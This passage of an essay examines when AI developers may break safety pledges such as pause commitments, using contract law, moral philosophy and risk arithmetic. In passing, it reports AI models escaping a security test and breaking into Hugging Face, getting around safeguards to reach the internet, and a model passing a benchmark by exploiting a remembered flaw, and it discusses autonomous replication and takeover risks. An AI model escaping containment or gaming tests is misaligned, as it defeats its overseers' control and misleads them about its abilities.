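E(*V* | *x*) = −10 + *k*(*x* + 10), where *k* = 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

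For *x* = 5, the expected true value is −10 + 0.5 × 15, or −2.5. The developer should expect the breach to do harm, and the chance that it is worthwhile is only about 36%. The estimate would have to be +10 for the expected true value to be zero.

The same assumptions make it possible to compare different rules for breaking pledges:

| Rule | Share of occasions on which the developer breaks the pledge | Average true value of each breach | Total value per 100 occasions |
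|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a pledge | 0% | None | 0 |
| Break it if the estimate is above 0 | 24% | −0.8 | −20 |
| Break it if the estimate is above 10 | 8% | +3.2 | +25 |
| Break it if the average of two independent estimates is above 5 | 11% | +3.9 | +44 |

A developer that breaks a pledge whenever its estimate is positive does worse than one that never breaks a pledge, but a developer that demands a high estimate does better than either. The example therefore supports a high bar rather than keeping every pledge. A second estimate makes it safe to lower the bar from 10 to 5 because the two errors partly cancel out, but only if the errors are independent. A reviewer who uses the developer's data and accepts its assumptions will repeat many of its mistakes.

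The results depend heavily on the assumed average. If breaking a pledge were neutral on average, an estimate of +5 would imply an expected value of +2.5, and any positive estimate would be good enough. If the average were −20, the same estimate would imply −7.5, and only an estimate above 20 would be good enough. The size of the error also matters. With the average back at −10, an estimate of +5 implies an expected value of +2 if the error has a standard deviation of 5, but −7 if the standard deviation is 20.

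Nobody has measured the true average. It may be negative because developers presumably expected their pledges to do good, and wrote pause commitments for moments when stopping would be expensive. But they wrote many of the pledges when they knew little about the systems they would later build. Someone who thinks the early pledges were badly designed can reasonably start from a higher average and accept a lower bar.

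The example also favors the developer by assuming that its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. A company that stands to make billions from a release may lean toward the answer it wants. It can also repeat the estimate. If the true value is −10, a single estimate has about a 16% chance of being positive, but with an independent estimate every month for a year, the chance of at least one positive result is about 87%. Real estimates would share some errors, so the real chance would be lower, but a company that needs only one favorable result has a good chance of getting it eventually.

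### When it is right to break a promise

The discussion so far has treated a pledge as a means to good results. Many philosophers think a promise also gives the promisor a reason to keep it that does not depend on the results.

In a 2007 article, Seana Shiffrin argued that contract law diverges from the morality of promising. Morally, people should do what they promised, but the law usually lets them pay damages instead. According to *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach* (Seligman, 2019), Shiffrin thinks the usual justifications for this rule conflict with how a morally decent person understands promises. If she is right, a developer cannot defend breaking a pledge by pointing out that businesses routinely break contracts and pay damages, because that conduct may be lawful without being a good model for how to treat promises.

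Shiffrin also doubts that a person can solemnly promise to do something unless a better offer comes along. Barbara Fried replied that much of the discomfort with such promises comes from the wording. Seligman agrees that nobody thinks less of a phone contract because it has an exit fee, but he accepts that a similar clause would change the character of a marriage. A pause commitment is more like the marriage, because a promise to stop unless stopping turns out to be expensive gives the public very little assurance.

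Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on the assurance the promise gives, and his principle of fidelity allows an exception for special justification. He distinguishes this duty from a weaker one to protect people from losses caused by expectations we have given them. We can often meet the weaker duty by warning people in time or compensating them. But someone who wanted assurance that a promise would be kept does not have it if the promisor is free to break the promise after giving a warning. On this view, a developer that announces in advance that it will drop a pledge behaves better than one that drops it secretly, but still needs a justification.

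Scanlon's wider theory suggests that a breach might be justified if no one could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it. People who need assurance could reasonably reject a principle that let promisors break their word whenever doing so produced slightly more total benefit. A principle that allowed a breach when it was the only way to prevent serious harm would be much harder to reject. A developer could therefore appeal to lives that the breach would save, but not to its own revenue.

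W. D. Ross reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, not harming others and doing good, and that we must judge in each case which is weightiest. He imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee, and breaking it to produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thought the extra unit would not justify breaking the promise, but a much greater benefit could.

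Ross held that an outweighed duty does not disappear. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress has acted rightly, but should still feel some compunction and make it up to the promisee. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took a similar position on Anthropic's change of policy in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Habryka thought the company was right to abandon an unworkable pledge, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise.

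Ross's view fits public pledges better than the theory of efficient breach does. It lets a developer break a pledge to avoid a disaster, but not for a small expected gain. It also explains why the developer owes something afterward even when breaking the pledge was right.

### How people judge a deliberate breach

Experiments on contracts suggest that much of the public also sees a promise as more than an option to perform or pay. The participants judged private deals, not AI policy, but the results help show what ordinary people take a promise to mean.

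In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and the psychologist Jonathan Baron surveyed people online about broken contracts. In one scenario, a contractor abandoned a home renovation for a better-paid job. In another, a neighbor negligently caused a gas leak that stopped the work. The homeowner's loss was the same, but participants were more punitive toward the contractor. They also judged a contractor more harshly for breaking a contract to make more money than to avoid a loss.

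*Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) reports that participants in that research set damages, on average, at 2.19 times what the promisee had expected to gain. Participants rated the breach above 5 on a scale from 1 (not immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral), even if the promisor paid the amount they had chosen. For an ordinary renovation contract, 75% thought the contractor should do the work instead of paying, and 66.7% thought a court should order it.

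Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman attribute these reactions to people's dislike of being exploited. They argue that people are most outraged when they have trusted someone who then deliberately profits at their expense. A developer that sought the public's trust and later broke its pledge to raise revenue would fit that description closely.

Other evidence suggests that many people judge a breach less harshly when the promisor pays full compensation. Shavell asked people to rate breaches on a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical). According to Seligman, the average was 2.41 when performance had become much more expensive and the description did not mention damages. It rose to 3.56 when the promisor would pay compensation. *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation* found that most participants did not consider a fully compensated breach immoral, whatever the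 promisor's motive. They objected when the promisor profited and the promisee did not.

The studies' findings therefore conflict on whether payment makes a breach acceptable, but they offer little support for breaking a promise without paying. A developer that breaks a safety pledge for profit normally pays nothing.

People's behavior varies more than a simple rule about promises would predict. In *Demand for Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) ran a game with real money at the University of Pennsylvania. One player, the Receiver, agreed to split $12 equally if the other player, the Sender, gave up a smaller sum. Once the Sender had done so, the Receiver could instead spend $10 on a task that paid between $11 and $30, leaving the Sender with $2. The Receiver could not share the extra profit. Of the participants, 18.6% would break the deal for any profit, while 27.9% would not break it even for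 the highest payout. The rest would break it only if the payout was high enough.

The Senders received no compensation, so this game resembles a safety pledge more closely than most studies of contracts do. The players were anonymous, though, and a developer that breaks its word in public has more to lose.

People also appear to feel more bound by promises they made themselves. Wilkinson-Ryan (2012), in *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract*, describes an experiment by Christoph Vanberg in which players could keep €14, or keep €10 and give a partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most pairs exchanged promises to share before Vanberg switched half of the players to new partners. Players were less generous to a new partner, even when they knew someone else had promised to share with that partner. An executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge might likewise feel less bound by it, although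 the company that made it is the same.

Companies may also view promises differently from the public. Seligman argues that most individuals think a contract obliges them to perform, whereas large firms treat it as a choice between performing and paying damages. He cites Federal Reserve research on American households that owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. Only about 5% of those that could afford their payments chose to default, although many would have been better off doing so. His account of firms rests more on economic theory than on experiments. If he is right, though, a developer may regard its pledge as a policy it can drop if it accepts the consequences, even when the public understands the pledge as a promise.

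### Efficient breach between states

States, like AI developers, often make promises that no court can force them to keep. In *Efficient Breach of International Law* (2011), Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argued that breaking international law is sometimes desirable. They thought a state that does so should bear the costs it imposes on other states but face no further punishment.

Trade law comes closest to this model. In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million worth of European goods a year, an amount based on the American exports lost to the ban. Europe could keep a rule that mattered to its voters if it accepted the tariffs.

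This arrangement depends on institutions that do not exist for safety pledges. A panel decided that Europe had broken the rules, arbitrators put a figure on the lost trade, and the United States could impose the cost itself. The harm from breaking a pledge to keep dangerous models secure is also harder to measure than lost sales, and it could threaten lives.

The trade system's remedies also generally apply only to the future, so a state can break a rule for several years while a case proceeds and owe nothing for that period. This weakness matters for pledges because an AI developer would need much less time. By the time anyone had agreed on how much harm an early release had done, the model might already be obsolete and its weights stolen.

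### What could stand in for payment

A developer that breaks a pledge cannot compensate everyone it has exposed to risk, but it can serve some of the purposes of damages in other ways, most usefully by providing a replacement safeguard. For example, if the promised filter for dangerous questions is not ready, the developer could restrict the model to a few vetted customers until it is. This reduces *H* directly, and if the replacement protects people equally well, they have lost little. The developer should have the replacement in place before it breaks the pledge, and someone outside the company should confirm that it works.

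Funding safety work is closer to paying damages. The money could support research or public defenses, such as early detection of new diseases, that benefit the same broad group as the pledge. Only spending beyond what the developer would have spent anyway counts as payment. The amount must also be large enough to change the developer's incentives. Giving $5 million to researchers would hardly do that if the company earned $1 billion from breaking its pledge.

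One way to set the amount would be a form of disgorgement, in which the developer gives up its profits from the model for as long as the promised pause would have lasted. This would not measure the harm to the public, but it would help test the developer's motives. A company that really believes an early release makes the world safer could still go ahead, while one that mainly wants the revenue would have less reason to. The test is imperfect because a release can also bring in customers and investment that pay off later.

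A developer could instead commit in advance to a sum in damages for breaking its pledge and place the money with a third party. Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, argued that agreed damages can efficiently insure against losses that a court would not otherwise compensate. The losses from a broken safety pledge fit this description well.

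But stating the damages for a breach in advance can make people more willing to break a promise. In online questionnaires for *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2010) asked people for the lowest financial incentive they would accept to breach a hypothetical contract. Some saw a contract that stated the damages, and others saw one that left them to the law. According to Seligman, people wanted a premium of 75% to 100% over the damages they would owe when the contract did not state them, and only 25% to 50% when it did. They also thought breaking a contract with stated damages was less immoral.

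Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, also warn that stating damages in a contract can make breach more likely. A well-known study of daycare centers found a similar effect outside contract law, when parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. If breaking a safety pledge carried a fixed fee, a developer could likewise come to believe that paying it bought the right to break the pledge. It would be safer to call the sum a penalty, set it high and still require the developer to explain the breach.

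Disclosure costs the developer the least, but it also does the least to make up for the harm. A developer that explains which pledge it is breaking, why, and how much risk it expects to add gives others a chance to protect themselves. A hospital might delay using the model, and a government might increase its monitoring. Disclosure also raises *R* by making the breach visible, and it gives outsiders a risk estimate they can check. But describing a new danger accurately doesn't by itself make the people exposed to it safer, so disclosure should accompany a replacement safeguard or a serious payment, not substitute for either.

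## Competition as a ground for release

A developer that breaks a pause commitment and says the public is safer as a result usually has its rivals in mind. Its argument goes like this:

1. A pause by one developer removes only the risk from that developer's own systems.
2. Other developers carry on, so models with the same capabilities arrive anyway, perhaps a little later.
3. Customers, investors and researchers move to the companies that are still releasing models, and one of those companies takes the lead.
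4. The developer that paused loses influence. It can no longer study the most capable models, and governments and other companies pay less attention to its views on safety.
5. The new leader is less careful, so the total risk is higher than if nobody had paused.
6. The purpose of the pledge was to reduce risk, so that purpose now counts in favor of dropping it.

The third step applies only to a developer at or near the front, because a company in fourth place has no lead to hand over. The fourth step depends on what the developer promised to stop. If it only holds back a release, its researchers can still study the finished model, so it loses revenue but not much knowledge. If it stops training, it may lose both revenue and knowledge.

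A pause does not always reduce a company's influence, either. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after its models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within a month, the heads of both companies were calling for slower development across the industry. The break-in and pressure from legislators probably explain more of that shift than OpenAI's example does, but there is little sign that pausing reduced OpenAI's influence.

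The fifth step is the weakest, because it depends on the developer being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside these companies, so their best evidence of care is how each company behaves when care would put it at a disadvantage. A developer that drops its pause to stay ahead removes some of the evidence that it should be ahead. Each company is also likely to consider itself the most careful, though at most one can be.

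### What one pause removes

Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, so most of the danger remains. That developer's systems posed an absolute risk of 2% and a marginal risk of 1.8 percentage points, which is the amount they added to the risk from the others.

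But all five can make the same calculation. If each decides that its own pause would achieve too little, nobody pauses and the risk stays at 9.6%. If they pause one after another, the risk falls to 7.8%, 5.9%, 4.0%, 2.0% and finally zero, with each pause removing slightly more risk than the one before. The philosopher Derek Parfit warned against this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

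A cut of 1.8 percentage points is also not small by ordinary standards. If the disaster would kill a million people, the cut saves about 18,000 lives on average. No inspector would let a chemical plant run a 2% risk of explosion because four equally dangerous plants stood nearby.

A developer's marginal risk equals its own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a disaster, so it falls far below the developer's absolute risk only when the others are very dangerous. If each of the five developers had a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 83%, and one departure would lower it by only 7 percentage points. If marginal risk determined developers' duties, those duties would be weakest when the industry as a whole was most reckless.

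For a pause to do harm, it has to make the rivals more dangerous, and by enough to cancel out what it removed. Let *p* be the risk from the developer that pauses, and let *q* be the risk from each of its four rivals afterward, up from 2%. If all four react equally, the pause breaks even when

(1 − *q*)⁴ = (1 − *p*) × 0.98⁴

| Risk from the developer that pauses | What the pause removes | Break-even risk per rival if all four react | Break-even risk if only one rival reacts |
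|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 points | 2.49% | 3.96% |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 2.25% | 2.98% |
| 0.2% | 0.2 points | 2.05% | 2.20% |

When all five developers are equally dangerous, one developer's pause becomes harmful only if each rival's risk rises by about a quarter or one rival's nearly doubles. If a developer with a tenth of its rivals' risk pauses, it removes very little risk, and even a slight reaction from the others would make the pause harmful.

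Developers who make the competition argument have the bottom row in mind. But a pause commitment takes effect only when a model is dangerous and the promised safeguards are missing. A company in that situation would struggle to justify claiming that its system carries a tenth of everyone else's risk.

The company would also have to show that its rivals would react by taking more risk. Rivals that gain customers and money might train larger models sooner, but they might also spend longer on testing if they no longer feel a competitor close behind them. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

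The result also depends on the kind of harm, because the risks from different developers are not always independent. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, one developer's refusal removes almost no risk. But in an accident such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the harm comes from the developer's own systems, and another company's poor safeguards do not reduce it. Competition is therefore a better reason to loosen a promise about misuse than to loosen a promise to keep a model contained.

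### Two escape clauses for a reckless rival

Some pledges deal with the problem in their own text. METR offered model wording in its 2023 proposal because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs, has a clause of its own. The two differ on almost every condition:

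| Condition | METR's model wording | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival must have done | Continued scaling in a way that creates unacceptably high risk | Developed or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards |
| How sure the developer must be | It believes this | It has rigorously confirmed this |
| Other remedies | It has exhausted them, including intensive lobbying for regulation | No requirement |
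| Effect on risk | Its own scaling may be unsafe | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Lower limit on safeguards | None stated, but rigorous testing continues | More protective than the rival's |
| What it must disclose | It tells employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe | It publicly acknowledges the change and shares information showing that it is still more protective than the rival |
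| What it must do afterward | Keep working with authorities on immediate limits for all developers, including itself | No requirement |

The clauses require nearly opposite statements. A developer using METR's clause admits that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate catastrophic risk, while one using OpenAI's says that its decision has not made the world meaningfully more dangerous. METR's clause is hard to use lightly because few companies would want to make that admission to a government. Once a developer has made it, however, the clause does little to limit how much risk the developer can take.

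OpenAI's clause limits the outcome more tightly, but how tightly depends on the word "meaningfully", for which the framework gives no figure. In the example of five developers, someone could describe 1.8 points as a fifth of all the risk or as a modest addition to a large total. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also has a weakness, because it lets a developer lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company. If the rival's filters block 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 90%, this condition alone would let OpenAI go down to 25%.

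METR's requirement to exhaust other remedies would improve OpenAI's clause. A developer might persuade a rival to withdraw a model, or a government to restrict it, and would then have no reason to weaken its own safeguards. METR's wording would also benefit from OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation, since a company can easily believe the worst of a competitor.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a risky system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, although OpenAI would find it hard to confirm what another company had built in private. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025).

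OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without the specific announcement that the clause requires. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

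### Whether OpenAI has used its clause

OpenAI's clause probably still stands. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, OpenAI still assessed models under the categories of the framework's 2025 version.

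There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. Doing so properly requires a public acknowledgment, which it does not appear to have made. Its conduct in 2026 also suggests that it was not looking for a way to match less careful rivals. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity, it reported in its *Safety overview* that it had significantly strengthened its protections. That summer it also voluntarily took on the expense of new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

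Invoking the clause would also leave OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* unchanged. OpenAI wrote that document, dated May 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and there is no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, so the lack of an exception is only a partial safeguard.

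### Google's weapons pledge

Google cited competition when it dropped a promise that had no clause about competitors. It had published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

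Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a company blog post. They wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was taking place in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They also noted that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people use.

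The competition they described predated Google's pledge. In 2017, a year before the pledge, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The purpose of the pledge also makes competition a poor excuse for dropping it. A promise not to build weapons is mainly about what the promisor will take part in. A company that promises not to sell guns can keep that promise however many guns other companies sell. A pause commitment is different because it is supposed to lower the risk of a disaster, and a rival's conduct can affect whether it works.

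Hassabis and Manyika's reasons make more sense as a change of mind about whether a company like Google should help democratic governments with defense. That may be a respectable basis for a new policy, but employees who joined Google because of the old one could fairly say that the company had changed its values without being forced to by circumstances.

### Rivalry as a changed circumstance

Competition usually fails the five-question test drawn from contract law. Companies were already competing when they made their pledges, so only a particular rival's later act can count as a new event. As in the *Canary Wharf* case, that act should be judged by how people described the risk when the promise was made, not by the more detailed description a developer looking for an excuse would give. For safety pledges, the original description is "a less careful company may get ahead", a risk METR was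 already discussing in 2023.

A developer whose pledge includes a competitor clause, as Anthropic's policies have done, should follow the clause. A developer that left one out chose to promise without it, though it could have copied examples from 2023 onward. Both accepted most of the ordinary risk of competition, and both knew far more about their rivals' plans than the public did.

Developers help create the pressure they complain about. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT the month before. A company that pushed its rivals to hurry has a weaker claim when it later says their speed forces it to drop a pledge. The pressure is only partly self-induced, because rivals make their own decisions. But this point can count against a developer even if it did not act badly, since the carrier in *The Super Servant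 Two* lost its excuse through a reasonable business decision.

Competition mostly makes a pledge more expensive to keep. A developer that pauses may lose revenue, staff and its place in the market, but its pause still protects people from the model it is holding back. The builders in *Davis* had to finish their houses at a loss for a similar reason. OpenAI carried out its security work in the summer of 2026 even though, as it acknowledged, the work caused great cost and delays to its research.

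An extreme cost could still justify an adjustment of the kind French and German law allow. Suppose a company has promised to keep a model in-house until an outside laboratory has tested it, and the laboratory needs a year. If the company would go bankrupt in the meantime, it could ask to use a second laboratory or to serve a small group of vetted customers. Either change would leave most of the protection in place. The risk of bankruptcy would not justify an unrestricted release.

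### When a rival's release defeats the purpose

A rival's actions can sometimes leave a pledge with no purpose. Suppose a developer has promised to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until the model has a reliable filter for dangerous questions. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no filter, so a would-be terrorist can get the same help for free. The developer is in much the same position as C. S. Henry, who had hired a room to watch a procession that did not take place.

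This is the best case for competition as an excuse, and evidence can support or refute it. The developer would need to show four things:

- **The rival's model has the same dangerous capability.** A rival's marketing is not enough. Someone should run the same tests on both models, because if the developer's own model gives better help, its release adds a new danger.
- **The people the pledge was meant to stop can get the rival's model.** Downloadable weights are strong evidence because nobody can recall them. A model that runs only on the rival's servers is weaker evidence, since the rival could add a filter or shut it down next week.
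- **The rival's safeguards do not work.** Testers should try to get around them and report how often they succeed. The rival's failure to publish a safety framework does not prove that its model has no safeguards.
- **The promised safeguard would no longer prevent much harm.** Even with an unfiltered model available elsewhere, a filter on a product with hundreds of millions of users may stop people who would never find or install the alternative.

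A developer that could show all this would be released from only one promise. A rival's unfiltered biology model does not affect a promise about cyberattacks or about guarding the developer's own weights. OpenAI's clause has the same limit, since it lets the company adjust safeguards only in the capability area where the rival has acted.

The case is harder to make when a rival is training a dangerous model but has not released it. The fear is usually that the rival's system will escape control or give its owner too much power. Building a second dangerous system does not by itself contain the first. The developer would have to explain how its own work would help, for example by finding software flaws so that maintainers can fix them before the rival's model exploits them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help defenders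 more than attackers. That could justify giving early access to the people who maintain important software, but not to everyone.

### When rivals slow down

A developer's excuse based on its rivals' conduct should last only as long as that conduct continues. The International Court of Justice treated Hungary's plea of necessity in the same way in the Danube dams case. A reckless rival may withdraw its model, adopt better safeguards or go out of business, so suspending a pledge is usually more appropriate than ending it. Neither METR's wording nor OpenAI's clause specifies when a developer must restore its original safeguards.

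This question became practical on September 12, 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four major laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers must pace their work. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly in as little as six months. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work.

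These statements did not commit anyone to a particular speed. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had yet to agree on what oversight and "slow" meant, or to follow through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that not doing so would show they wanted favorable regulation or an advantage in the coming election.

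The statements nevertheless weaken the competition argument for the companies whose leaders made them. Before September, a developer could plausibly say that it would be slowing down alone. Afterward, a general remark about the race was no longer enough, and the developer had to explain why it did not believe rivals who had publicly agreed with it, preferably by citing something a named company had done.

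China is the main reason that competition did not disappear altogether as an excuse for abandoning safety pledges. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries allows, and that slowing down more would create a serious national security risk.

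Amodei's version of the argument allows pauses but limits their total length. If American companies were six months ahead and Chinese companies kept up their pace, a two-month pause by all the American companies would leave them four months ahead, and three such pauses would use up the lead. A developer that refuses a short pause because of China should therefore say how large it thinks the lead is and how much of it the pause would use up.

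Two developers did slow down that autumn. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

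The delays show that leading developers can accept some competitive disadvantage without an agreement that binds everyone. They were short, though, so they show little about whether a company could survive a year-long pause. They also came when public pressure had made caution unusually attractive.

A pause by one company can benefit the public even if its competitors carry on. According to Lotz, Anthropic delayed its training to address safety and security concerns. If that work makes its next model safer, the public benefits. A critic could reply that a short delay by one company gives the world very little extra time, but this benefit doesn't depend on dangerous capabilities arriving later.

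A developer that suspends a pledge because of a rival could make the pledge easier to enforce later by naming the event that will restore it. The developer might promise to put its filter back within 30 days of the rival's withdrawing the unfiltered model, or to resume a pause once the other leading laboratories have stopped training above a stated size. Such conditions work only if companies can check on one another. Otherwise, any developer could keep its pledge suspended by saying it suspects the others of cheating. OpenAI has called for governments to make such monitoring easier.

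## New capabilities and new evidence as grounds for release

A developer can also base its case for release on its own models and tests instead of its rivals. Take the earlier promise to withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filter is reliable. A new model crosses the threshold, the filter is not ready, and the developer wants to release the model anyway. It could make any of four claims:

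1. The danger proved smaller than it had assumed. Novices who use the model still cannot make the weapon.
2. The threshold or test proved a poor measure. The test consists of textbook questions, which reveal little about skill in a laboratory.
3. The safeguard proved unattainable in time. The best available filter misses too many dangerous questions, and a better one is years away.
4. The capability arrived as foreseen. The model can do exactly what the pledge described, and the developer now thinks the pledge does not suit such powerful systems.

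Developers often combine these claims by saying that they have learned from experience, but each claim needs different evidence and justifies a different change.

### What each claim can justify

If the danger is smaller than the developer assumed, the pledge no longer has a purpose, and the developer can fairly drop it. In a contract case, a court would ask whether the developer had reason to know this when it made the promise. That matters less here, because nobody loses any protection if the danger was never there.

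The developer needs evidence about the danger itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sketched a suitable trial, in which biologists write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with a GPT model as well. If those with the model do no better, the model adds little danger. A lack of disasters is much weaker evidence, especially if the promised safeguards were in force the whole time.

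A developer with a poor test has a reason to replace the test, but it has learned nothing about how dangerous its model is. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, however, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, so it built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, but kept the threshold the same. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

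The claim that a safeguard is unattainable resembles impracticability, but a developer bound by an if-then commitment can still perform by waiting. The groundnut seller in *Tsakiroglou* had to ship around the Cape when the Suez Canal closed, and a developer that cannot build its filter can likewise keep the model in-house. The claim is stronger when the pledge offers no alternative, as with a promise to run a specific test by a set date. Even then, it excuses the developer only while the obstacle lasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to trying not to lower its safety goals simply because it could not achieve them, although the company also cited unattainable security when it replaced its pause commitment.

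The arrival of a foreseen capability does not release a developer from its pledge, because the pledge was made for that event. This is true even if the capability arrives sooner than the developer expected. Developers tied these commitments to capabilities instead of dates because nobody knew when the capabilities would arrive.

### Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint

Anthropic claimed in 2024 that the danger of "autonomous replication" was smaller than it had assumed. The concern was that a model might earn money and use it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model with some of the abilities needed to do this would trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on LessWrong, the threshold was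 a success rate above 50% on relevant tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the measure for this threshold much the same but turned it into a checkpoint with weaker consequences. A model that can do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically. Instead, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards. It also aims to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reaches the checkpoint.

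Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3.

That is the right kind of reason, but Anthropic gave its conclusion without the supporting evidence. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had "downgraded" the threshold without explaining its reasoning, and asked why it needed more flexibility after a year of learning about the risk. The complaint is slightly too strong, since the changelog contains a short explanation, but outsiders could not check that explanation. Anthropic could have described what a model with these abilities would still be unable to do, and why that made replication unlikely.

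Two facts count in Anthropic's favor. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, with ASL-3 security as the minimum, and this covered part of its concern about autonomy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also reported that Anthropic's models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds, so the company was not changing the rule to release a finished product.

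### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the label "Critical" for the most dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, one way to qualify is to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. The framework's 2023 and 2025 versions treat such a model differently:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model must be able to exploit zero-day flaws without human help | All software projects | Many hardened real-world critical systems |
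| How OpenAI judges safeguards | It repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model and scores it again | It assesses each safeguard and how well it works |
| Further development of a Critical model | Allowed if the new score is High or lower | Halted until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, then allowed if they sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Release of a Critical model | Allowed if the new score is Medium or lower | Allowed if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

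The new definition of Critical made the pledge stricter, because a model no longer has to be able to attack all software for the rule to apply. Mowshowitz had objected in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the original Critical thresholds seemed too high.

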